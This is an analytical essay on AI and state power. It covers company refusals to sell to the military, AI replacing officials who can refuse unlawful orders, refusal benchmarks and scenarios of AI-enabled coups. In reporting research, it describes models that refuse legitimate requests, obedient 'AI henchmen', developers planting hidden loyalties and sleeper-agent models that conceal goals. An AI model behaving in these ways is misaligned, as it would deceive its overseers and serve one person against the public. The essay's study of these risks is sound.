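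The plan assumes that randomly chosen people can speak for everyone else, and that those in power would listen. Some evidence supports the first assumption, or at least suggests that such deliberation is practical. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organization trained a model on principles they had gathered from about 1,000 Americans. But companies organized both exercises. In January 2026, a small team within Anthropic rewrote Claude's "constitution", with advice from outside experts and from the model.

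Landemore acknowledges that her first stage would run on the companies' own models, and she cites an Economist investigation that found models often have more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries studied. She expects the final text to have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces and many signatories violate daily. An assembly might have more influence if a legislature commissioned it and promised to vote on its recommendations, but it would then be less independent of the state.

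### Four test cases

Four cases make it harder to choose a principle just because it favours the side one already likes. Ball supplied two of them, the jet and the search records. The other two are more difficult for Anthropic's defenders. Most of the verdicts below follow from the writers' premises, but the writers did not state them.

| Position | A jet maker limits altitude | The military demands Google's search records | A statute expressly permits mass surveillance | A company refuses a lawful, popular defensive use |
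|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected control | Certification is fine, a ban is not | Google should sell if the law allows it | The supplier should help | The refusal is wrong |
| State power | Neither matters unless the maker is indispensable | The state will get what it badly needs | The statute changes little | The state will override it |
| Company refusal | Either is fine if the buyer signs | Google may refuse | The supplier may still refuse | The company may refuse |
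| Plural control | Both are legal, but the ban is unwise | Google may refuse | The supplier may refuse unless a law compels it | Buy elsewhere, or compel help in an emergency |
| Public deliberation | Too specific for an assembly | An assembly could set a limit in advance | An assembly could object but not overrule | Too slow, unless it set rules beforehand |

A jet maker that certifies its aircraft only below a certain altitude is giving technical advice, and the air force can still fly higher at its own risk and lose the warranty. If the contract forbids flying higher, the maker decides. Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons combined a technical reason, that the models were not reliable enough, with a refusal to let the department go ahead at its own risk. Luckey's side has a good case here, because the military is used to testing weapons. But the comparison is incomplete, because a jet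 that fails mostly endangers its crew, while an autonomous weapon that fails may kill bystanders who accepted no risk.

The search records in Ball's argument about property are a much harder case for elected control. If a company must never be stricter than the law, Google should sell them, yet few people would call its refusal a corporate seizure of power. A defender of Luckey could say that his principle covers weapons and foreign policy, not records about voters. That restriction is sensible, but it would also protect Anthropic's limit on surveillance of Americans.

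If Congress expressly authorized mass surveillance, Amodei would lose his best argument, that the law has failed to keep up. He would have only his claim that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, which is a matter of conscience. Thayer, who wants Congress to settle the matter, would have to accept the statute, at least until a court found it unconstitutional. Patel denies that anyone has a duty to help an elected leader carry out mass surveillance. His point would still hold, because a law that lets the government do something does not by itself require a particular company to help. Congress could add that requirement, but it would then have to defend forcing companies to help as well as the surveillance itself.

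Last, suppose a company's executives dislike a war and will not let their model help intercept missiles aimed at American cities. The use is lawful and nearly everyone wants it. People who supported Anthropic because sellers are entitled to refuse have to support this refusal too, or admit that they cared mostly about which uses Anthropic refused. Wiblin openly cares about both the right to refuse and the use refused, and argues that judging a decision by its result as well as by who made it is not hypocritical. Ball's answer is the most practical: the government buys from someone else or, if nobody else can do the job in time, uses a law Congress wrote for emergencies.

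### Facts and legitimacy

Evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Thompson and Patel differ over how many companies will be able to build the strongest models in a few years, which also determines whether one company's refusal can block the government or only inconvenience it. Testing can show whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon, once someone has decided how many mistakes are acceptable. Experience will make it clearer whether the government can force all the companies to give in, and how much a citizens' assembly influences anyone's behaviour.

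Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Luckey and Michael would let the executive decide anything Congress has not prohibited, while Amodei sees the lack of a law as a reason to hold back. They also disagree about whether a company's owners keep a right of conscience when the customer is an elected government. Landemore and Luckey both appeal to the people, but Luckey means the officials they elected, while Landemore means the people themselves, after they have had time to deliberate.

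A statute limiting the government's use of AI would satisfy nearly everyone in this debate, and many of them ask for one. Without it, the most defensible arrangement is to let the government reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, and to let the supplier refuse to sell without being punished. But this works only while the government has somewhere else to buy. If one company pulled far ahead of the others, its refusals would start to resemble government decisions, and the case for public control would be much stronger.

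## Government power when AI replaces officials who can refuse

Officials were refusing to carry out government orders long before any company refused to sell the government a model. A president cannot personally audit a tax return or arrest anyone, so every order, lawful or not, passes through people who may balk at it. Some legal scholars fear that AI will let presidents do without those people. Their argument has four steps:

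1. An order does nothing until someone carries it out.
2. The people who carry out orders can refuse, delay, resign or leak.
3. An AI system does these things only if someone has built it to.
4. Replacing staff with AI therefore makes unlawful orders cheaper to give.

How much this matters depends on how often refusal has actually stopped anything.

### What refusal has stopped

In September 1972 the White House wanted the Internal Revenue Service to investigate almost 500 supporters of George McGovern, Richard Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Nixon's White House counsel, John Dean, gave a list of their names to the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee the following year.

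In January 2021 Donald Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general. Clark wanted to send Georgia's officials a letter claiming that the Justice Department had serious concerns about the state's presidential vote, which Trump had lost. The department's leaders told Trump that they would resign together if he appointed Clark, and he backed down. Trump had appointed those leaders himself, as Nixon had appointed Walters and Shultz, so neither case involved a hostile civil service frustrating an elected president.

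Officials' ability to refuse has also failed as a check on government power. While Walters was protecting McGovern's supporters, staff in a unit of his own agency kept files on more than 11,000 people and groups, many of them chosen for their politics. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the next official in line fired him. In February 2025 several prosecutors resigned rather than drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, and the Justice Department found someone else to sign the request to dismiss it.

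A determined president can usually keep asking officials until one agrees. But this takes time, and the public learns that something is wrong. The 1973 firing led to the impeachment inquiry that ended Nixon's presidency. In the Adams case, the judge dismissed the charges permanently so that the government could not pressure the mayor by threatening to revive them. With an obedient machine, Nixon would not have had to look for a willing official, and nobody would have resigned in protest.

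### Officials with nothing to fear

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents, systems that can do a skilled person's computer work, that are loyal to whoever directs them and have no separate commitment to the law. A human official can go to prison for deliberately violating someone's constitutional rights, but an AI henchman can't, so its main reason to obey the law would be to keep its boss out of trouble. If it expected nobody to find out, it would break the law whenever that helped its boss.

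Today's models are not henchmen in this sense, because their developers train them to refuse some requests. The worry is about models that a government could order or build for itself. O'Keefe and his co-authors are also thinking of fully capable agents that could seek warrants, decide who gets benefits or give instructions to police. They point out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks to go along. Whether AI would make an outright seizure of power feasible is a separate question. Most abuses are smaller than a coup. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine tax agents that single out the government's opponents for audits, as Walters refused to do for Nixon, and leave no record of the decision.

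### One president and three million employees

Rozenshtein (2025) makes the constitutional version of the argument in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. Under unitary executive theory, from which the lecture takes its title, the Constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president's personal control. The Supreme Court has been moving towards this theory, for example by letting Trump remove members of the labour agencies. But one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, whatever the law allows. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, recalls that staff stall, misread guidance or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen".

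Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this. An administration could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then run every memo and draft rule through it. He estimates that even a studious president has time for only 20 or 30 issues. The model could be used to infer the president's position on the rest, such as wetlands permits and organic labels.

His real example, from early 2025, is cruder. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign. It later used AI to judge whether the tasks employees reported each week were critical. A supplier can refuse effectively only if it still controls the model, and Meta had no practical way to refuse because anyone can download Llama.

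Besides this tighter control, Rozenshtein lists four ways in which AI could expand what presidents can do: near-permanent emergencies, mass government messaging, secret military systems that act too fast for oversight, and "perfect enforcement". The last is the most relevant here. Congress set harsh penalties for many offences assuming that prosecutors would ignore trivial cases because they lacked the staff to pursue them. If software can find every violation, a president could punish them all, and might even claim that the constitutional duty to "take Care" that the laws are executed requires it. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each of them.

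Selective enforcement is probably a nearer danger than total enforcement, which would anger millions of voters at once. If software can find a violation by almost anyone, an official who wants to hurt a critic only has to look up the critic's name. This resembles what happened in Hungary and Turkey, where governments used ordinary legal powers against chosen targets.

The president would never see most of the decisions that a presidential model made in his name, and Rozenshtein only partly addresses this weakness. He suggests asking the president to check a sample, but the aides who choose the training data and write the instructions would still have a great deal of influence. Such a system might take power from civil servants and give much of it to a few unelected people in the White House.

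There is also a democratic case against the friction that Rozenshtein wants to keep. Voters choose a president partly to change what agencies do, and an official who quietly stalls a lawful policy overrides them. Palmer Luckey's complaint about companies that refuse lawful military uses also applies to civil servants. The best answer is to defend only the refusal of unlawful orders, although officials who stall rarely say whether they think an order is unlawful. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (Farrell, 2026) makes a related distinction between DOGE's supporters, who wanted a bureaucracy that responds mainly to the people at the top, and other reformers, who want to free officials to respond to the public. Some of the same software might serve either aim.

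### The price of reading everyone's file

Governments have also had too few people to read all the information they collect. Much of people's privacy in practice came from this shortage, because records that nobody had time to read did little harm.

Suppose an agency holds a file on each of about 260 million American adults, and each file takes an hour to read. If each reader works 2,000 hours a year, reading every file within a year would take 130,000 people, more than three times the FBI's workforce. At $100,000 per reader, that would cost $13 billion.

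An hour's reading is about 15,000 words, or roughly 20,000 tokens. The whole collection would then be 260 million × 20,000 = 5.2 trillion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read it for about $5 million. In late 2025 developers' list prices for reading text ran from around ten cents per million tokens for small models to around $5 for some of the strongest, which gives this range:

| Price per million tokens | One reading of every file | A reading every day for a year |
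|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $520,000 | $190 million |
| $1 | $5.2 million | $1.9 billion |
| $5 | $26 million | $9.5 billion |

Even the most expensive single reading costs 1/500 as much as human readers would. It also costs far less than the $30 billion a year that Dwarkesh Patel estimates for watching every security camera, because text is more compact than video.

This calculation leaves out some large costs. The agency has to obtain the records, legally or otherwise, and match them to individuals. The model's output costs more per token than its input. Above all, somebody has to deal with the model's mistakes. If 10,000 of the 260 million people are of real interest, and the model judges 99 percent of files correctly, it will flag 9,900 of them and about 2.6 million other people. Spending an hour checking each flagged file would take about 1,300 staff-years. An agency that did not mind harming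 innocent people could skip this checking, but careful surveillance would still need staff, though only about a hundredth as many as before.

### What American agencies do with AI

Federal agencies already use AI to read about people and identify them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has a language model that summarizes tips from the public. An analyst sees the summary before reviewing the details, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's inventory of AI uses.

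DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes another ICE tool, ELITE, which pulls addresses out of messy records such as warrants and criminal histories. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the app also combines data from several agencies into dossiers, maps where people are, and scores how reliable its information on each target is. The government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires. One ICE officer told Loftus that new recruits could open the app before passing a background check.

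Agents also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. They first used it in May 2025, according to FedScoop. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that the app misidentified the same woman twice during one immigration raid, although ICE had called its results "definitive".

The number of such tools is rising. ICE reported nearly twice as many AI uses in 2025 as in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), and the FBI went from 19 to 50, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. These counts are rough because an inventory lists a minor office tool and a system for choosing whom to arrest as one use each, and because the Justice Department withheld some entries.

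Federal policy requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, roughly those whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact but then decided it was not. FedScoop found that the department appeared to use such exemptions heavily. As with Pentagon guidance on autonomous weapons, an agency is interpreting the rule meant to restrain it.

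This evidence supports the claim that AI makes surveillance easier more strongly than the claim that it replaces people who can refuse. ICE added more than 12,000 employees at about the time ELITE appeared, so the app was helping a growing workforce. At least some ICE officials also still leak information. Five told Loftus that colleagues were working, with the app on their phones, before their background checks were complete.

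### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI can help a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with contracts in which local police bought facial recognition. Purchases rose after unrest, with the largest increase in the following quarter.

It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because the police buy more of the technology where they expect unrest. The economists addressed this by using weather conditions that make protests more likely and that the police can't control. The same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition for the police. AI purchases by other parts of local government made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from general wealth or modernity.

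Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is the closest evidence here that the technology replaces staff, although the study did not test whether the remaining officers were more obedient. Beraja and his colleagues also caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest at home. This makes the earlier finding more relevant outside China, but it shows who buys the technology, not how well it works for them. Neither study covers language models, which can read files in addition to recognizing faces. The Chinese results should not be applied directly to the United States,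 where people can sue the police and vote out the officials who direct them.

### Can a bureaucracy do without people?

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, think the whole picture of an automated state is naive. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that agencies have to balance demands that share no common measure, such as speed and fairness, so there is no right answer for computing to find. They object to the idea that a bureaucracy is just a machine for carrying out the leader's wishes, with disobedient staff as its main defect. They say adding AI to an agency will solve some problems and create others.

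They also argue that every large organization relies on simplified summaries of the world, which leave information out. A model trained to fit a regime's ideology will tend to leave out whatever the regime would rather not know. Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain on the basis of those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A model might also give different answers to officials who word their questions differently, which would let clever subordinates steer it. This is a good objection to Rozenshtein's presidential model, which could leave subordinates the same slack it was meant to remove.

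Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give some reason to expect the opposite. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. In their model, powerful AI weakens that obstacle by recording local knowledge that people used to carry in their heads and by letting the centre process far more of it.

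Even if Farrell and Shalizi are right about administration, their argument is a weaker response to the fear about unlawful orders. A government can harass its critics even if it runs farm policy badly. Mao's government survived the famine, and nobody was safer because its statistics were false. A ruler might not have to replace the whole bureaucracy, only automate the few offices that choose whom to audit, search or detain, and much of that work is reading and sorting records.

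AI's errors and slow adoption are only partly reassuring. An unreliable tool may deter an agency if mistakes lead to lawsuits or embarrassment. But if the harm falls on someone else, as it did on the woman whom Mobile Fortify misidentified, the agency may keep using the tool. Slow adoption helps if Congress uses the extra time to act.

### Courts and inspectors

Besides staff, courts and inspectors general can check an agency. A court can stop one, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case, but only when somebody knows enough to sue. Anthropic learned of the orders against it from public posts, but someone whom software has put on a list without notice may never find out. The watchdog group American Oversight sued for records of how the administration uses Palantir's tools, and described the suit as a response to growing privacy concerns (American Oversight, 2026). The inspectors general whom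 Trump fired might have found secret uses of software from inside the government.

AI could make government actions easier to review, because software can record everything it does, while an official can forget or lie. But this works only if the agency keeps the log and someone outside the agency is allowed to read it. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for the hardest case, in which a system that nobody can fully explain is also kept secret for national security reasons.

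When an AI system replaces an official, there may also be no one to hold legally responsible for harm. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the doses, and he is permanently harmed. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the note by itself, he could not sue it under that law, which applies only to a "person". The nurses acted in good faith, and some states are almost immune from such suits, so the prisoner could get nothing.

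The example works only if no human ordered the forgery, because the prisoner could sue an official who had. So the gap in liability is widest when a system has broad goals and nobody gives it a specific unlawful instruction. An official who wants to avoid being sued might prefer that arrangement. Congress could close much of the gap by making states liable for what their AI systems do.

### Building the refusal back in

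The third step of the argument has a possible remedy, because developers can train AI to refuse. O'Keefe and his co-authors propose "law-following AI", agents that serve the people who direct them but will not break core laws on their behalf, such as criminal and constitutional law. The law would give these agents duties without giving them rights. Congress could refuse to pay for government agents unless the executive first used a specified test to show that they met the standard.

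One difficulty is deciding what the law forbids. Government lawyers often write opinions that justify what the president wants, and a model that accepts those opinions will refuse very little, but letting it overrule them would give it the power of a judge without being appointed as one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this among their open questions, since the Supreme Court might decide that requiring AI to refuse illegal orders intrudes on the president's authority to interpret the law. A workable rule would probably limit refusal to clear violations, such as disobeying a court order or targeting people because of their political party.

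Another difficulty is that reading 260 million files might not break any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the concern that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at scale.

For this reason, Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, goes beyond the law. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed in the past, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic itself asks. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Helping with an extreme and flagrant attempt to seize control is one of the few things Claude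 must never do, whatever the argument for it. Anthropic leaves lesser cases to Claude's judgement, and the document acknowledges that the law itself might change for the worse.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, compares this passage to conscientious objection, which societies usually reserve for soldiers, doctors and others with real moral commitments. The comparison only partly holds, because the absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions but don't require it to prevent other people's. Anthropic also urges caution about acting alone, because the model often lacks context and cannot check what people tell it. Claude can therefore refuse as Walters did, but it should be much slower to take evidence to Congress, as he did next. That caution is sensible, since a model that reports people on a mistaken suspicion would also be dangerous, but it means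 that Claude's refusal would only partly replace the protection an official like Walters provides.

The "many hands" are also less independent than they sound. A president has to win over enough of the thousands of officials, who have different consciences, whereas thousands of copies of one model will mostly respond alike. If the model's training to refuse holds, a president can't go down the line until someone agrees, as Nixon did in 1973. If it fails, or if someone finds wording that gets around it, every copy may comply.

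The government could also choose a supplier whose model refuses less, or retrain one that anyone can download. Anthropic has said that some of its own specialized models do not fully fit the constitution. The government might also split a job into pieces, since a request to match names with addresses looks harmless on its own. The constitution accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a serious harm.

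### How often models refuse now

The closest test of whether AI models would refuse such requests is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which sent 24 American and Chinese models hundreds of requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost any, 14.5 percent of those in which someone else lost power and the user gained none, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user took power from someone else. In this last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when one person lost power to 41.3 percent when a whole society did.

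All 24 models followed this order, so they do seem to respond to who loses power. But even when a society stood to lose power, they helped more often than not. The average refusal rate across all three kinds of request ranged from about 1 percent for the most compliant model to 35 percent for the least compliant, a difference that would matter to a government looking for an obedient model.

Plenty of power-seeking is legitimate, so low refusal rates are not necessarily a fault. In the study, even asking for help to get a rival's job counts as a power grab. The requests also named no methods, so the researchers did not specifically test unlawful orders. They also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before answering. With it on, models might refuse more often, or they might find more reasons to help.

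A second study, *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), is more troubling. It asked models to help people get around rules that did not deserve obedience, because the authority behind them was illegitimate, the rules themselves were unjust or absurd, or the case called for an exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In most cases they discussed the reason for breaking the rule, but they often refused anyway.

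The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different requests and asked different questions. Together they suggest that current models may be more sensitive to whether someone is breaking a rule than to whether the rule or the ruler is legitimate. That tendency would be dangerous in AI that replaces officials who can refuse, because an unlawful order from the top usually comes as an instruction from the authority in charge, and the person who resists it looks like the rule-breaker.

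A better test would give a model the job of a tax or immigration official, with real tools and a plausible memo from the agency's lawyers, and include an unlawful instruction among the routine ones. It would also have to check that the model kept doing its lawful work, since an agency would soon replace one that refused everything. Congress would need a test like this before it could make government funding depend on law-following AI, and it would have to assign the testing to someone outside the agency that wants to use the model.

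## Could a president or an AI company use AI to seize power?

A soldier who refuses to help shut down Congress may prevent a dictatorship, but some researchers think AI could eventually make that soldier unnecessary. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies AI strategy, made this case with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report. The report considers AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, hacking and similar work. It argues that a few people who controlled such systems might take over even an established democracy, because AI would do work that has always required many supporters.

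### Why coups have needed supporters

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Filan, Davidson explains how military coups can succeed without AI, even though the officers who attempt them often start with only a small part of the army behind them. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he says that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to join the winning side by guessing what the others will do. While soldiers believe that the army supports the government, they will arrest a plotter even if they dislike the government. If they come to believe that the army has changed sides, they will go along with the new rulers, even if most of them would rather not. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough, as long as the rest cannot find out in time that they agree in opposing the coup.

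The new rulers then have to run a country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one. The military government needed civilians to cooperate, and they became less and less willing.

Davidson uses the term "executive coup" for both self-coups and executive aggrandizement. Mature democracies very rarely have military coups, but they are less safe from executive ones. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He also cites Hungary, where voters have since removed Orbán. That outcome fits Davidson's argument reasonably well, because Orbán still depended on many people he could not replace.

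An American president would find it hard to persuade soldiers to keep him in power illegally. Davidson says they are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be loyal too. By Singh's logic, that expectation protects the republic, because a soldier who expects everyone else to refuse has good reason to refuse as well.

### What AI could offer instead

A leader could replace people with AI that obeys only him. This would be worrying even in a tax office, but Davidson and his co-authors consider the armed forces the most dangerous case. Nobody would have to persuade robot soldiers that a coup was going to succeed. Davidson told Filan that current law might allow the government to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. Davidson and his co-authors expect militaries to be careful with fully autonomous weapons, but fear that competition with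 other countries will make militaries rush. Obedient AI would also help a ruler after the coup. A general strike is much less effective if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and a government that lost people's cooperation, as Ghana's did, would no longer need it.

A developer could also build AI with a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users and the law but really serves one person. The authors worry most about the leaders of AI projects, who control how their models are trained. AI already helps to build its successors, so a leader who had replaced most of his researchers with loyal AI could have it pass that loyalty to each new generation without anyone else knowing. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Those experiments show that a model can conceal a goal, but not that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations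 of retraining and outside testing.

A coup would not require every military AI system to be disloyal. Davidson describes an automated force in which 10 percent of the systems secretly serve a plotter and the other 90 percent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He thinks the 10 percent would be enough. Refusing to act would leave the plotter unopposed, though developers tend to treat refusal as the safe choice. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whom military AI should obey when two people both claim to be president.

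Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. Davidson describes an executive coup as a long struggle in which a leader and the institutions that resist him try to outmanoeuvre each other. A leader with far better AI than his opponents would have better legal advice, propaganda and plans. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because people with weaker AI would find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty or see what a loyal workforce was doing.

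The paper combines all this in an invented story. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because his project is far ahead of everyone else's. The military deploys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

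Reeves is a government appointee, not a president or a chief executive, so putting AI under government control does nothing to prevent his coup and may make it easier. But in the story, the coup depends on several failures: no human researchers remain who could notice what he is doing, no rival has a comparable model, and the military relies on systems from one source. A government that avoided even one of these mistakes would be much harder to overthrow.

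### An estimate of 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 under the online name nonplus, estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves heads of government. The two largest contributors are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader forming an alliance with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percent, mainly because their own government would probably notice their growing power and could stop them.

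The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost everything, arrives this century, and that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Solving alignment would be good in most respects, but it would also make this kind of takeover possible, because nobody can rely on AI to seize power for them if it might not do as they ask.

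The overall chance of reaching the outcome in this way is therefore a product of three numbers:

chance of superintelligence this century × chance that alignment is solved if it arrives × 0.23

The first two columns of this table contain invented values, chosen only to show how much they matter.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Fewer than 25 people in control | Company leaders only |
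|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23% | 8% |
| 90% | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 30% | 3% | 1% |

Someone who accepts all of nonplus's reasoning could thus end up with a figure of 9 percent or even 3 percent. After the past year's progress, a low number in the first column is hard to defend, so for most people the second column will make more difference. But a low number in the second column is hardly reassuring, because if developers fail to solve alignment, AI may take control for itself, which would also end the republic. The product also leaves out the chance that a small group seizes power with weaker or less reliable AI.

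The 23 percent estimate is not very reliable either. nonplus gives wide ranges, and describes the figures as partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's opinions more consistent, but it adds no new information.

The one other published guess to compare with the 8 percent comes from Kastner (2025), *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which tells a story in which a chief executive secretly makes his company's models loyal to himself. Kastner's team put the chance of a chief executive effectively becoming dictator of the world at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI does not take over on its own. The 8 percent falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for it.

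The 23 percent is also often the wrong number for questions about the American republic. If a foreign autocracy overtook the United States in AI, a handful of people might control the future without a coup in Washington. But a president could end the republic and still have powerful rivals abroad, which would not count towards the 23 percent. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States alone.

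### Could a company outgrow the state?

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason to think a government might not be able to stop a company. She argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, a society will need AI to find flaws in its software before attackers do, to spot AI-assisted fraud, and eventually to defend against intelligent drones. Militaries will come to depend on AI completely.

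At present several companies could supply that AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But Cotra argues that a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because the leader would make much more progress in that time.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models, which only their developers hold, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It uses test data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

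Now suppose AI speeds up research until the length doubles every month, while the followers remain 4.4 months behind. The ratio becomes 2^4.4, or about 21, so the leader's AI is now far more capable than theirs even though the lag in months hasn't changed.

The leading company has that advantage only until the others catch up, but Cotra describes two ways it could use that time. It could sell its AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would then rely on one company. If the models were loyal to the company's chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the government might as well be in the hands of foreign agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

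The second possibility seems much less likely to work in a few months. Even if AI could design a weapon in an afternoon, people would still need time, factories and materials to build and test it. Companies are also small next to states. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company near 1 percent would have to grow about 25-fold to match the largest national economy. It could be dangerous before reaching that size, but growth on that scale would be hard to hide.

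Progress may also slow down before it gets that far. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists possible outcomes of inventing AI as capable as people. The first is "Not much", in which bottlenecks hold up further progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope. The paper gives no view there on how likely this outcome is.

A reader commenting on the essay as Linch thought partial or full nationalization of the AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would then decide what goals frontier models have and when to release them. Events in 2026 favour this view. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, and the company had to ask the courts for protection. But nationalization would only transfer the dangerous advantage to a president, who already commands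 an army.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

Several of these arguments depend on one company or government having much better AI than everyone else. No company has such a lead among the models on sale today. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied.

Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's current score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for hacking and related skills.

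| Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| General, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |
| General, average gap (Epoch AI's figure, in Mozilla's report) | Best open models | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Best open models | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months |

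If someone seized control of all the closed models tomorrow, their opponents would still have open-weight models about as good as the best AI of last September. At today's speed of progress, that is a real protection. It is weaker in hacking, where open-weight models are about twice as far behind, and Davidson and his co-authors consider hacking one of the most useful skills for a coup. Open-weight models can also help a president seize power, since he could have one retrained to obey him.

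These comparisons cover only released models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been hard to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Some staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The gap between the leading companies and everybody else is therefore larger than the table shows, but outsiders do not know by how much.

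So exclusive access has already begun, although at least two competing companies have it. The same report is also evidence that the alignment condition is not yet met. A chief executive who tried to seize power with a model that the company's engineers struggle to control would face serious legal risk, as well as the risk that the model might not do what he wanted.

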